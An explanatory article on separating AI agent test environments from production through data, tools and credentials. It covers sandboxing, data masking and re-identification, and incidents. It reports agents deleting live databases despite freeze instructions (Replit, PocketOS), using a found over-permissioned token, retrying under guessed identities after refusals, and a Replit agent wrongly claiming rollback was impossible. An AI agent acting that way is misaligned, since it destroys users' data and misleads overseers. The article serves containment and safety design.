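# Separating test environments from production: data, tools and permissions, and how far separation contains AI system failures

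## What a test environment is and what separation means

A test environment is a system for trying out software, or an AI model, before live use or apart from it. Production is the live systems on which real users, records, money or services depend. Software teams keep the two apart because new code contains faults, and nobody knows in advance where they are. A fault that destroys invented records on a spare machine wastes an afternoon, while the same fault in production can destroy a company's customer data. How well this works depends on how complete the separation is, which has become harder to judge since companies began giving AI systems whole tasks to carry out by themselves, sometimes in a test environment that still had some connection to production.

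A change to a program usually passes through several environments. A developer writes it in a development environment, often on their own computer. It then moves to a test environment in the narrow sense, where people or automated checks test it against known cases. Next is staging, which the team builds to resemble production as closely as it can, so that it can find problems with installation scripts, data migrations and heavy load before the change reaches customers in production. Companies divide these stages differently, and a small company may have two environments while a bank has six. In the wider sense, "test environment" means any environment other than production, including staging.

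### Finding a fault and limiting its damage

Test environments are meant to find faults before release and to limit the damage if a fault occurs during testing. People often treat these as one purpose, but they conflict. Finding faults requires test fidelity, a close match with production in the respects that affect behaviour. Limiting damage requires containment, which means keeping the effects of a failure inside the environment where it began. A staging system with real customer records and a working connection to the payment provider will reveal many faults, but a failure there can harm real customers. An empty computer with no network is safe, but tests on it will reveal very little.

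In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) treat fidelity and containment as separate assumptions behind any conclusion drawn from a bounded test. Fidelity concerns which features of the real setting the test reproduces, and containment concerns how much harm is possible while it runs. They also warn that when engineers connect software to a simulated machine, a credential stored on the host computer may be real and can give access to systems well beyond the simulation.

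The word "sandbox" hides this difference. In computer security a sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a program can reach. AI researchers and regulators use the word for a good deal else, and Singh and colleagues sort the uses into five overlapping types:

- simulations, such as virtual streets for driving software
- digital twins, which are models linked by a data feed to a real machine or factory
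- security ranges, where people stage attacks on practice systems
- regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises a limited trial
- agent-based environments, in which an AI model works through tasks with websites, tools and stored state

Only some of these contain the system being tested. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and may operate in the real world, and a digital twin typically has a live link to the thing it models. Singh and colleagues reserve "AI sandbox" for an environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. Everyday usage is looser, so when a company says its agent ran "in a sandbox", readers cannot tell from that alone which systems the agent could reach.

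### What AI agents change

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that executes typed commands), a browser or a database client. The model alone only produces text. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the surrounding software that turns this text into action, including its tools, memory, permission limits and execution loops. The harness and the machines it runs on matter at least as much for separation as the model does, because they determine what a command can access or change.

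A colleague can read an ordinary test script before it runs, but an agent chooses its commands as it goes and may try different ones when something blocks it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured this with small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on nine database systems. In one task the agent had to remove an old table from staging, but its identity lacked permission to do so. In 127 of 288 trials it tried again under another identity whose name it had guessed, and the databases refused every attempt. In another task the agent had to free disk space. After being refused permission to empty or drop a whole table, it deleted rows from the same table with a command that its permissions allowed, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The behaviour requires no ill intent, since the agent is looking for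 another way to reach its goal after a refusal. The main models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, so the rates are weak evidence about those systems.

The other difference is speed. In April 2026 an agent doing a routine staging task at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the production database and the backups stored beside it. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said this took nine seconds, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. That is too little time for anyone to read a log and press a stop button. More generally, greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks,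 and Safeguards*.

An AI agent can do damage while carrying out a legitimate task, even with no attacker involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them, the system failed without an adversary triggering the failure, and 87 of those 92 events caused real harm. Because the registry includes only disclosed events, its counts don't show how often such failures occur.

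### Data, tools and authority

To contain a failure of this kind, a test environment needs its data, its tools and its authority all separate from production.

Data separation means that tests neither read nor change live records, and that one test run cannot read or write another's stored state unless that is intended. Checking any command means finding out whose records it changes. The database's name is a poor guide, because a table labelled "staging" may share storage with a live table or feed its changes back to it.

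Tool separation means that the programs, interfaces and network paths available in a test connect only to test systems. A database client in staging may connect to the live server because somebody copied a settings file, and the screen may look the same as usual.

Authority separation concerns identities and credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. Authority is separate when production refuses every credential that a test can obtain, including keys left in forgotten files as well as the one the developer handed over. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an anonymised team of three developers who had switched off the prompts to approve each command, and whose development environments contained credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents deleted tables in production. The team lost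 nothing because the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, but the same credentials could have led to a loss during another task.

When a separation fails, something leaks, and the direction matters because the harm differs:

- Production can leak into test, as when a team copies real customer records into staging. More people and programs can then read them, and the breach of privacy is complete before any test has gone wrong.
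- Test can leak into production, as when a trial deletion, payment or message takes effect on real people.
- One test run can leak into another, when it leaves behind a file or an altered record that the next run picks up. The later result then no longer measures what the tester thinks it measures.

The definition of a separate test environment in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers leakage in both directions between test and production. Leakage between test runs gets less attention, though experiments depend on preventing it. Kaya and colleagues restored each database to the same starting state before every trial and verified the reset. Without that step, they could not have told the damage one agent caused from damage left by the previous agent.

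### Boundaries and instructions

Some teams have relied on a sentence in the prompt, such as "do not touch production". This instruction influences what the model attempts, but it doesn't block an attempt the way a technical boundary does. Course slides from UT Austin describe a boundary as limits "that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while written instructions affect what the model tries but not what the program allows. Anthropic cautions that a rule matching the text of a command does not cover the same program invoked in a different form, and it recommends a sandbox for limits that should hold however the command is written. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that, in a sandbox, the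 operating system restricts which files and network addresses the command and any processes it starts can access.

The best-known failure of an instruction happened in July 2025, when an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. Kumar and colleagues record that it did so "despite repeated instructions not to make changes". Kaya and colleagues discuss this case alongside the PocketOS deletion and a third, in which an agent working on an infrastructure migration destroyed the production database of the site DataTalks.Club. In all three cases, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. These cases became known because they went wrong, and nobody counts the times an agent read "do not touch production" and complied. An instruction may well make such attempts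 rarer, but it does not limit the damage when an agent makes one.

### One mistaken command, four environments

An invented example shows how the separations affect a single error. An online shop keeps its customer table in production and has a staging database with 10,000 made-up customers. A developer asks an agent to remove duplicate records from staging. The agent writes a delete command that treats any two records with the same surname and postcode as duplicates, so a married couple who share both would count as one customer entered twice. The command contains this error in every version below, and only its surroundings change.

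When data, tools and authority are all separate, the command removes 1,400 staging records, only 300 of which were true duplicates. The developer notices the count, finds the faulty rule and rebuilds the staging database from a script in a few minutes, and no customers are affected.

With only data separation removed, staging holds copies of real customer records, and a synchronisation job set up to keep them current carries changes in both directions. The agent connects only to staging, and its password would not work in production. That night the job, which has its own valid permission, repeats the deletions in the live table. Real customers lose their accounts although the agent never contacted a live system. The agent has also read their names and addresses, which would have been a leak even if the delete command had been correct.

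Suppose instead that the data are separate but the tools are not, and the agent's database client connects by default to the live server. The same command goes to production with a staging password, production rejects the login, and no record changes. Only authority separation protects the shop here, and that protection would be missing if the live service required no credential. For example, if each deletion in staging also triggers a call to the shop's real order service, and that service accepts any request from inside the company network, real orders with matching customer numbers disappear.

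If only authority separation is missing, the agent holds a password that production would accept, but its client and network paths reach only staging. The command does what it did in the safe version. Because nothing looks wrong, this is the easiest gap to leave open. If a path to production then opens, for instance through the wrong default connection just described, production accepts the password and the command immediately deletes real customer records. The PocketOS agent was in a similar position. According to Kaya and colleagues, it hit a credential mismatch during its staging task, found a token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file, and used the token on the storage that held production data.

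Their experiments include a case similar to the duplicate-records one. They scripted a staging clean-up to run against production, under an identity valid in both, on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB. Least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task requires, did not prevent the loss in any of the three. Neither did a filter that blocks dangerous-looking commands, nor the two together, because a clean-up identity is allowed to run ordinary deletes. Live agents also confused the two environments without a script. On Valkey, another database, the researchers had every connection open on the production data unless the agent switched. A note told the agent which data was which, but in 24 of 72 trials of a simple deletion task it deleted production customers instead of staging ones. In those trials, the environment's default connection determined which records were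 deleted, despite the instruction in the note. The one-in-three rate is not an estimate for other settings, because the researchers chose this layout and their models handled Valkey badly in general.

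## Keeping test data apart from production data

In the Valkey trials, agents could delete production customer records because they could connect to the production data. Giving a test its own data avoids this, but somebody has to decide where the records come from. The most realistic records are in production, and copying them out creates new risks. Teams supply test data in five main ways, which they often combine.

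| Method | What goes in | What a test can change | What stays realistic | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Every production record | The copy | Volume, links between records, odd cases | Anyone with access to the test can read about every customer |
| Subset | Some production records and those they refer to | The copy | Real values, but not volume or rare cases | The same exposure, for fewer customers |
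| Masked copy | Production records with identifying values replaced | The copy | Volume, links and most patterns | The remaining fields can identify a person in combination |
| Synthetic records | Invented records | The invented records | Only what the author or the generating model put in | Little, unless a model learned from real records; invented records can pass for real ones |
| Copy-on-write branch | Everything the original held when the branch began | Only the branch's own version | As much as a full copy | The same exposure as a full copy |

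Testing on a full copy of production data finds the most faults, because real tables contain cases that testers might not think to invent, such as a customer with 9,000 orders or a surname with an apostrophe. But a full copy also exposes every customer's data, often under looser access rules than in production. If a customer asks the company to erase her record, staff also have to find and erase it in every copy.

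Subsets of production data reduce the exposure but are harder to build than they look. An order refers to a customer and a product, so the script that selects orders must copy both, or the test will fail on broken links that production doesn't have. Subsets can also miss rare cases. If ten customers in a million have some unusual kind of account, a random 1% sample will contain none of them about nine times in ten.

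Masking replaces values such as names and email addresses with stand-ins. The same address must get the same stand-in in every table, or the links between records break. Anyone who obtains a list matching stand-ins to originals can reverse the masking. Masking may also miss names in free text, such as a neighbour mentioned in a delivery note. It can hide faults too. If a script turns every surname into "Smith", the test data loses the apostrophes and long names that would have broken the form.

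Synthetic records may come from hand-written rules or from a statistical model fitted to real data. Hand-written rules don't expose any customer's data, but the records contain only what their author thought of, and an author who forgot that some people have no surname will probably have forgotten it in the program as well. A fitted model preserves patterns nobody wrote down, such as how spending varies with age, but if it follows the data too closely, it can reproduce an unusual customer's real record almost exactly.

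### Why removing names is not enough

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Hospital data that US states collected often included postcode, birth date and sex but not names, so anyone with both lists could match them and attach a diagnosis to a named voter. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from 1990 census figures that these three fields were enough to single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people.

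The Cambridge list shows why so many people are unique. Two sexes, five postcodes and a century of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, but the city had only 54,805 voters. Sweeney uses the term quasi-identifier for a set of fields that singles people out in this way, even if no field in it is unusual on its own.

*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) gives a lower estimate than Sweeney's, 63% with the 2000 census and 61% with the 1990 census. Since both figures are lower, population change doesn't explain the gap. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's method and could only guess that the 1990 data by postcode were too coarse about age.

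Golle's own method is easy to follow. Census tables give people's ages but not their birthdays, so he assumed that births fall evenly across 365 days. Suppose n people in one postcode share a sex and a year of birth. Any one of them is unique if each of the other n − 1 has a different birthday, which happens with probability

(364/365)^(n − 1)

For Americans under 50, the median size of such a group was 200, which gives a probability of about 58%. The probability rises to 95% in a group of 20, as in a thinly populated postcode or among the very old.

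Less precise birth dates make people much harder to identify. Golle found that 4.2% of people were unique when the date included only the month and year, and 0.2% when it included only the year. A masking rule that keeps just the year therefore removes most of the risk from these three fields, but the team can no longer test a discount that starts on a customer's 65th birthday.

People who are not unique may still have little protection, and k-anonymity measures how much they have. A table is k-anonymous if every record in it has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 other records. With k = 5, somebody who knows a customer's postcode, sex and year of birth can narrow the search to five records at best. Golle found that when the postcode was replaced with the much larger county, 14.8% of Americans were still unique by county, sex and full birth date, and 43.6% were in groups of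 five or fewer.

The measure has two weaknesses. If all five people in a group have the same illness, the searcher learns the illness without knowing which record is whose. Somebody must also decide in advance which fields an outsider could know. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* describes a hospital dataset, without names or street addresses, that Washington State sold for $50. Some of the records matched newspaper stories that named a person and gave the reason for the hospital stay, such as a car accident. In an online shop's data, an order date and an unusual purchase could identify a customer in the same way.

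Naming a person whose record is unique takes a second list with that person on it. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Sweeney later examined volunteers' profiles from the Personal Genome Project. About 579 of them gave a postcode, birth date and sex, and she named 241, or 42%. (Madeleine Ball of the project objected in a comment that the project describes itself as "non-anonymous".) So 63% and 87% are estimates of how many people an outsider could single out, and how many the outsider could name depends on what other lists are available. A company cannot know what those lists are when it fills its staging database, which is a good reason to treat a masked copy as personal data.

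### Database branches

Copying a large database takes time and storage, so teams may be tempted to share one copy between many tests. Copy-on-write branches provide separate copies while using little of either. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* explains the idea for files, as two layers that appear to a program as one. The base layer is the read-only original. When the program changes something, the new version goes into the second layer, and later reads of it come from there. Everything unchanged still comes from the base.

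A test that rewrites 2 gigabytes of a 500-gigabyte database therefore needs only about 2 gigabytes of extra disk space. fn2's engineering post *Forking Postgres in 300ms* describes giving every preview of a program its own disposable database in about 300 milliseconds. Nine of these databases took 454 megabytes in total. These are one engineer's figures for one system, but if other systems need similarly little time and disk space, there is little reason for two tests to share a database.

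A database branch keeps a test's writes out of production, but a test run on a branch of the customer table can still read every customer's record. Teams can also mask one copy of the data and branch from it, so that each run gets a private database with no real names.

An agent also makes changes outside the database, where it may install packages, edit files and start programs. *StateFork* (2026), from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, notes that after a few steps the state that matters extends well beyond the database tables. DAPLab therefore built software that branches and restores the agent's whole computing environment, although it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

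### Backups and storage shared between runs

If separation fails and a test deletes live records, a backup helps only if whatever deleted the records could not also delete the backup. For example, one administrator account may have permission to delete both, or both may be stored on the same disk volume. PocketOS lost its database and backups together because they were stored in the same place. A database branch is no substitute for a backup, since its unchanged records exist only in the storage it shares with the original.

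A replica, a second database that continuously copies the first, does not protect against deletion, because it copies the deletion too. A database can also be restored to an earlier state, but only as far back as its saved history goes. Neon, a company that hosts databases, typically keeps up to seven days of history for apps built on Replit. That is plenty if a user sees a table disappear. But if a faulty clean-up rule has been merging customer records unnoticed for two weeks, every saved version will contain the damage.

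Restoring data also changes production. If a shop rewinds its live database to noon, it loses every order placed after noon. It is safer to restore the old version as a separate database and copy the missing records across, and people need to practise this before they depend on it.

Storage shared by several test runs needs a different precaution. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent the same programming problem twenty times, and on the third run the agent leaves its solution in a shared folder. The agent can read that solution in later runs, and the evaluator records seventeen successes that may show nothing about its skill. Agents in different runs can also leave each other messages there, so the evaluator can't treat the runs as independent.

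The team can reset the storage before every run or make it read-only. With an overlay, deleting the layer of changes restores the base. Read-only storage suits material that every run needs, such as a reference dataset, provided nobody has already left anything in it. The agent's memory must be reset to the same point as the data. If only the data is reset, the agent will look for records that no longer exist. Neon recommends saving an agent's conversation and its database snapshot together so that both can be restored.

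### The Replit deletion of July 2025

The deletion at Replit happened because development and production shared one database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run subscription-software companies, was "vibe coding" an app, which means building it by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

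Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. No platform setting enforced them, and SaaStr writes that a true freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* confirms that a single database served preview, testing and production, although the team had assumed that the preview and live versions of the app used different databases.

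When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account of its actions without a reliable record of why it took them. The agent also wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, as he said in a post quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. Replit had announced a "time travel" feature in May 2025, and its documentation described rollbacks that included the database. The data survived because the platform kept earlier versions and Lemkin tried to restore one despite what the agent had told him.

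The seriousness of this production failure is open to dispute. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* calls "production" a rather grand term for a quickly built pet project, and notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts. According to heise online, Lemkin said that the deleted data was real but the app was a demonstration. The case is therefore weak evidence of how an established company's controls would perform. However, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable" in a post quoted in Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

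Within days, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation so that it could answer questions about rollbacks correctly, and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart, as Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) records. The changeover confused at least one user, who reported in the forum thread *Development Database?* that a database full of live customer data had been labelled "Development Database" overnight and that no production database was visible.

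According to Replit's *Development and production*, each app currently has separate development and production databases, and the agent can edit only the development one. Programs find their database through a setting that has the same name in both environments but a different value in each, so the same code uses development records while the user is building the app and live records once the app is published. For most apps, the agent can also view production data through a read-only replica.

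This meets half of the definition of data separation used here, because the agent cannot change live records through this route but can still read them. The guarantee covers only the production database that Replit manages, so a user who stores the password for another live database in the workspace has to protect that database separately.

Development can still affect production through publishing, which applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. Suppose the agent removes a column of phone numbers in development because the code no longer seems to use it. Publishing would remove the column from production, along with every customer's number. Replit flags changes that could lose data and waits for the user's approval, so protection at this point depends on the user reading the warning.

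Replit uses snapshots in both development and production. According to Neon, which supplied the databases, each checkpoint in an app's history became a branch of its full state, including code and data, so a user could, for example, preview the app as it stood three days earlier. Since December 2025, new development databases have run on Replit's own infrastructure. Before publishing, a user can also try the new version in a "publish preview", a temporary, isolated copy of production. This can show whether a change will damage existing records, but whoever runs the test can see real customers' data.

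When Replit introduced separation for new apps, older apps kept a less visible connection. When a user copied an app under the previous system, the copy inherited the original's database setting, so both apps and their published versions wrote to the same records. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost a year after the deletion.

### Test prices that appeared as live ones

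Test data can also do harm when it gets into production. Replit allows some users to copy their development data into production when they first publish, and warns that this data may include test accounts and sample records. Once these are mixed with real customer records, a sales report will count them too.

In one public example, on the evening of July 3, 2017, financial websites including Google Finance and Yahoo Finance showed Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all trading at $123.47. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* counted 24 affected securities. Amazon had opened that day at $972.79, so it appeared to have lost 87% of its value, while the games company Zynga seemed to have risen 33-fold from $3.65, as the reporter Tas Bindi noted.

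The $123.47 prices that some websites showed for Nasdaq-listed stocks were test data. Computerworld's *US tech stock prices go haywire thanks to test data glitch* quotes a Nasdaq statement that the UTP, a system that distributes prices for its listed shares, had sent out test data as part of its normal process and that "certain third parties improperly propagated the data". By this account, Nasdaq's own systems worked as intended and the recipients were at fault, though Nasdaq had an interest in saying so. According to a Nasdaq spokesman quoted in Mondo Visione's *Data Glitch Affects Nasdaq-Listed Stocks On Some Websites* (2017), actual prices did not change and nobody completed a trade at $123.47.

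The exchange kept its own trading separate from the test, but it could not control what other companies did with the data it had sent them. When test records go to outside recipients, each recipient has to recognise and discard them, and any that doesn't will present them as real. Sending test records through a separate channel that live displays never read avoids relying on every recipient to filter them out. Implausible test values also make an error easier to notice. Two dozen companies at the same price looked obviously wrong, but a test that moved each price by 2% could have been mistaken for an ordinary evening's trading.

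## Keeping test tools and network paths apart from live ones

Nasdaq's test prices reached the public over the same channel as real ones. An AI agent's test actions can similarly reach a live system, because each action passes through several pieces of software before it takes effect, and a mistake in any of them can send it to the wrong place. The agent could therefore refund a real customer even if the test database contains only invented ones.

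### From the request to the effect

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example is testing an agent that handles complaints, and the agent decides to refund a test order. The runtime, not the model, makes the refund. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The runtime, the part of the harness that runs the agent's loop, gives the model a description of each available tool. The model replies with structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here a refund tool and an order number. The runtime reads the text, calls the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

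If the runtime offers both a test refund tool and a live one, the model chooses between them from their descriptions and may choose the wrong one. Pirch and colleagues point out that a "skill", a written description of how to reach some goal, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the conversation.

Next, the tool needs an address to send the refund to. It usually reads this address from a setting that differs between environments, like Replit's database setting, so a settings file copied from production brings the live payment address into staging. A missing setting can be as bad if the programmer made the live address the fallback. It is safer for the program to stop with an error when the setting is missing.

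A setting often holds a name, such as "payments", which a directory on the network translates into a machine's numerical address. If staging uses the same directory as production, a correct setting can still lead to the live payment server. But if staging has no network route to that server, a call to the wrong tool or address fails, and the developer sees an error.

Finally, the service that answers may call other services. The shop's test payment service might be separate from the live one but send its receipts through the company's only email system. If the test order contains a customer's real email address, that customer gets a receipt for a refund that never happened. Checking the network address the agent contacts is therefore not enough, and somebody also has to trace the calls that service makes.

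A live service and its test copy usually reply in the same format, so a reply such as "refund accepted" rarely shows that a request went to the wrong one. Adding the environment's name to every reply is a simple way to make the difference visible in the logs.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the public a real alert during a drill. Phones, televisions and radios in the state carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, although there was no missile. *Remarks of James Wiley* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications in the United States.

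The drill was supposed to end with a test message that went no further than a federal gateway. Whether the message stopped there depended on which template an officer chose from a drop-down menu that listed test and live alerts together. Officers used the same screen and login for both. Before sending either kind, the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and gave no further chance to review the text.

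At 8:05 that morning the night-shift supervisor telephoned the day shift, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included "this is not a drill". The day-shift supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not there to supervise. At 8:07 one officer picked the live template and clicked "yes". A minute later that officer's own phone sounded, which was the first sign in the room that the alert had gone out.

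The agency cancelled retransmission at 8:12, but a cancellation does not recall messages already received or tell people they are safe. The agency had no procedure for a false alert, and it sent a correction over the alert systems at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

In a written statement, the officer reported hearing "this is not a drill", missing the word "exercise" and believing that the attack was real. The FCC could not test this account because the officer refused to speak to its investigators. If it is true, the officer meant to send a live alert and did not simply misclick, so a separate screen for live alerts might have changed nothing. Requiring a second officer's approval would probably have prevented the alert, since the others in the room had understood that it was a drill. The FCC's final report also lists the lack of such a check as one of the causes, as quoted in the Honolulu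 Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018). If the account is wrong and the officer meant to send a test, the shared menu is the obvious explanation.

Wiley called it "troubling" that Hawaii's alert software did not distinguish the test environment from the live one. At other agencies, staff commonly have to select the live environment at login or open a separate application to send a live alert, and some software marks the two environments with colours or watermarks. Hawaii afterwards required two officers to validate every alert and every test, and asked its software supplier to distinguish the two environments more clearly.

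For an AI agent, the equivalent of the menu is a single tool that takes "test" or "live" as an argument. Leaving the live option out of the tools that a test loads is a better fix than colours or a confirmation prompt, because the agent then can't choose it. Colours won't help an agent that reads only text, and a prompt won't help if the agent can answer it.

### Substitutes for live tools

With the live refund tool gone, something else has to answer the agent's request. Developers use four main kinds of substitute.

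A stub returns an answer written in advance. A refund stub, for example, might reply "accepted" to every request. It contacts no other system and takes minutes to write, but it keeps no record of earlier requests, so an agent that refunds the same order twice gets "accepted" both times and the test passes. The stub also rejects refunds only for reasons its author anticipated.

A fake is a simplified but working version of a service, such as a small payment system that keeps its balances in memory. It would detect the second refund. However, it repeats any misunderstanding its author had about the real service, and it becomes outdated when that service changes. Fakes often don't reproduce the real service's timing. If a fake replies instantly, testers can't see what the agent does when the real service takes a minute. The agent may assume the refund failed and send it again.

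Some payment providers offer a test mode in which invented card numbers work and no money moves. Its formats and rules tend to match the live service more closely than a business's own imitation would, since the same company maintains both. It still leaves out the cardholder's bank, which may decline a payment for reasons the provider can't reproduce. A test mode also needs a connection to an outside company, and sometimes only the key sent with a request determines whether the request is treated as test or live.

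A language model can also simulate the tool. It reads the tool's description and the agent's request, then writes a plausible reply. This lets a team try an agent with hundreds of tools without building any of them, but the replies may be inconsistent. For example, the model may report an order as refunded and two steps later list it as unpaid. It may also hide the agent's mistakes. If the agent asks about an order that doesn't exist, a real service returns an error, but the model may invent the order.

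All four substitutes give up some fidelity for containment. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulated gripper was too perfect and the simulated clock too regular. A poor substitute may still be the right choice for an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes substituting a simulated environment wherever an agent's work would touch anything resembling production.

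### The Inspect toolkit and its three kinds of isolation

Substitutes work for tools that a team can foresee. An agent that writes and runs its own programs may try to contact things that nobody prepared a substitute for, so the environment itself has to limit what those programs can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built software for this purpose. Its open-source framework Inspect runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* adds a set of sandboxes and divides isolation into three kinds:

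- tooling, which covers the tools a model may call and whether it may execute code
- host, which covers whether the model can escape to, or take over, the machine that runs the sandbox
- network, which covers the outside systems it can contact, including the internet

A team sets each of these according to the evaluation's risk. A model that practises breaking into computers needs much more host isolation than one that answers chemistry questions without tools. The toolkit launched with three options: Docker Compose, which runs sandboxes as containers on one machine; a Kubernetes plugin, which runs larger sets of containers; and a Proxmox plugin, which supplies virtual machines for high-risk work. AISI has helped its US counterpart CAISI, the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, and other evaluators adopt these sandboxes.

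Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which keeps the testing program out of the environment where the agent can edit files. Inspect and the sandbox are still connected, and AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day try to attack Inspect's code through that connection.

AISI presents the arrangement as a security benefit, but according to its technical documentation, *Sandboxing*, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, outside the sandbox, even with a sandbox switched on. Only the work that this code explicitly hands over runs inside. The standard shell tool hands over its commands, but the web search tool does not use the sandbox at all, and a tool that a researcher wrote may also open internet connections from outside. An agent whose sandbox has no network can therefore still read the web through a search tool. One of the environments a team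 can select, called "local", provides no sandbox. Knowing that a team used Inspect is therefore not enough to know what its agent could reach.

### Why a shell undermines a list of tools

The simplest way to restrict an agent's tools is to permit only a short list of them. This works when each tool does one narrow thing. For example, a refund tool that accepts only an order number can't delete a database, though it could still refund the wrong order.

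An agent with a shell can run any program on the machine or write a new one. If the shop removes the agent's email tool but leaves it a shell, the agent can still write a few lines of code to send an email, which will go out if the network allows outgoing email. The same applies to a removed database or file-deletion tool. Once the agent has a shell, its reach depends on the machine, the network and the available credentials, and leaving other tools off its list hardly restricts it.

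Pirch and colleagues count executing a shell command as one tool, alongside searching the web and querying a calendar. A list of ten tools can therefore look restrictive even though one of them, such as a tool that runs shell commands or Python code, can do the work of the other nine. AISI's tooling category avoids this problem by covering the ability to execute code as well as the choice of tools.

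Removing the shell works for agents that don't need one, such as an agent that sorts customer emails. A coding agent needs a shell to run the programs it writes, so its limits have to come from the host and the network.

### Process restrictions, containers and virtual machines

A program must make a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. Methods of host isolation differ mainly in which kernel receives these calls.

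| Method | How it confines a program | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel refuses certain files or system calls to that program | The machine, its kernel and most of its software |
| Container | The program gets its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| Container with a substitute kernel | A separate program handles the system calls | The kernel, but the program can't call it directly |
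| Virtual machine | The program runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel | The physical machine and the software that divides it up |

Process restrictions add little overhead and suit a program whose needs are known in advance, such as an image converter that reads one folder and writes to another. They are harder to write for an agent, which may need a compiler in one step and a browser in the next.

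A container looks to the agent like a separate machine, but it shares the host's kernel. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. A flaw in the kernel can therefore expose the host and all its other containers. AISI also warns users not to rely on an ordinary user account to restrict the agent inside its container, because a capable model may obtain administrator rights.

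A virtual machine has its own kernel instead of sharing the host's. Docker, which makes the most familiar container software, now runs coding agents in lightweight virtual machines called microVMs, according to its *Isolation layers*. An agent inside one can't reach the host's processes, its files outside the project folder or any secrets the user hasn't passed in, according to a University of Cambridge guide. The agent can still destroy work in the project folder if it has write access.

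Shared folders can weaken any of these methods. By default, Inspect blocks Docker sandboxes from writing to the host's folders, because an agent with that access could alter the files that determine what later runs may do.

Stronger isolation also limits what a test environment can run, according to METR's documentation. METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect, with a "standard" level that usually means an ordinary container and a "strict" level that uses a substitute kernel or a virtual machine. None of the strict options can give a sandbox access to a graphics processor, which many machine-learning tasks need. If a team allows the processor anyway, that part of the sandbox runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel. When such a task also runs untrusted code, METR recommends compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring or human approval. Some browsers also fail on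 one of the virtual machines because they try to create their own sandbox.

Virtual machines can also slow work down. On a type that records every program before letting it start, a script launching programs one after another started about 35 a second on half a processor. On the same type without the wait for recording, it started about 410 a second. Most of the slowdown therefore came from the record-keeping, which a team may want for other reasons.

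CrowdStrike combines the methods by putting agents in containers with system-call filters, and the containers in a disposable virtual machine. An agent that escapes its container still has to escape the virtual machine. These layers protect the host, but an agent inside the virtual machine can still send a real refund if the refund tool has the live payment address and the network is open.

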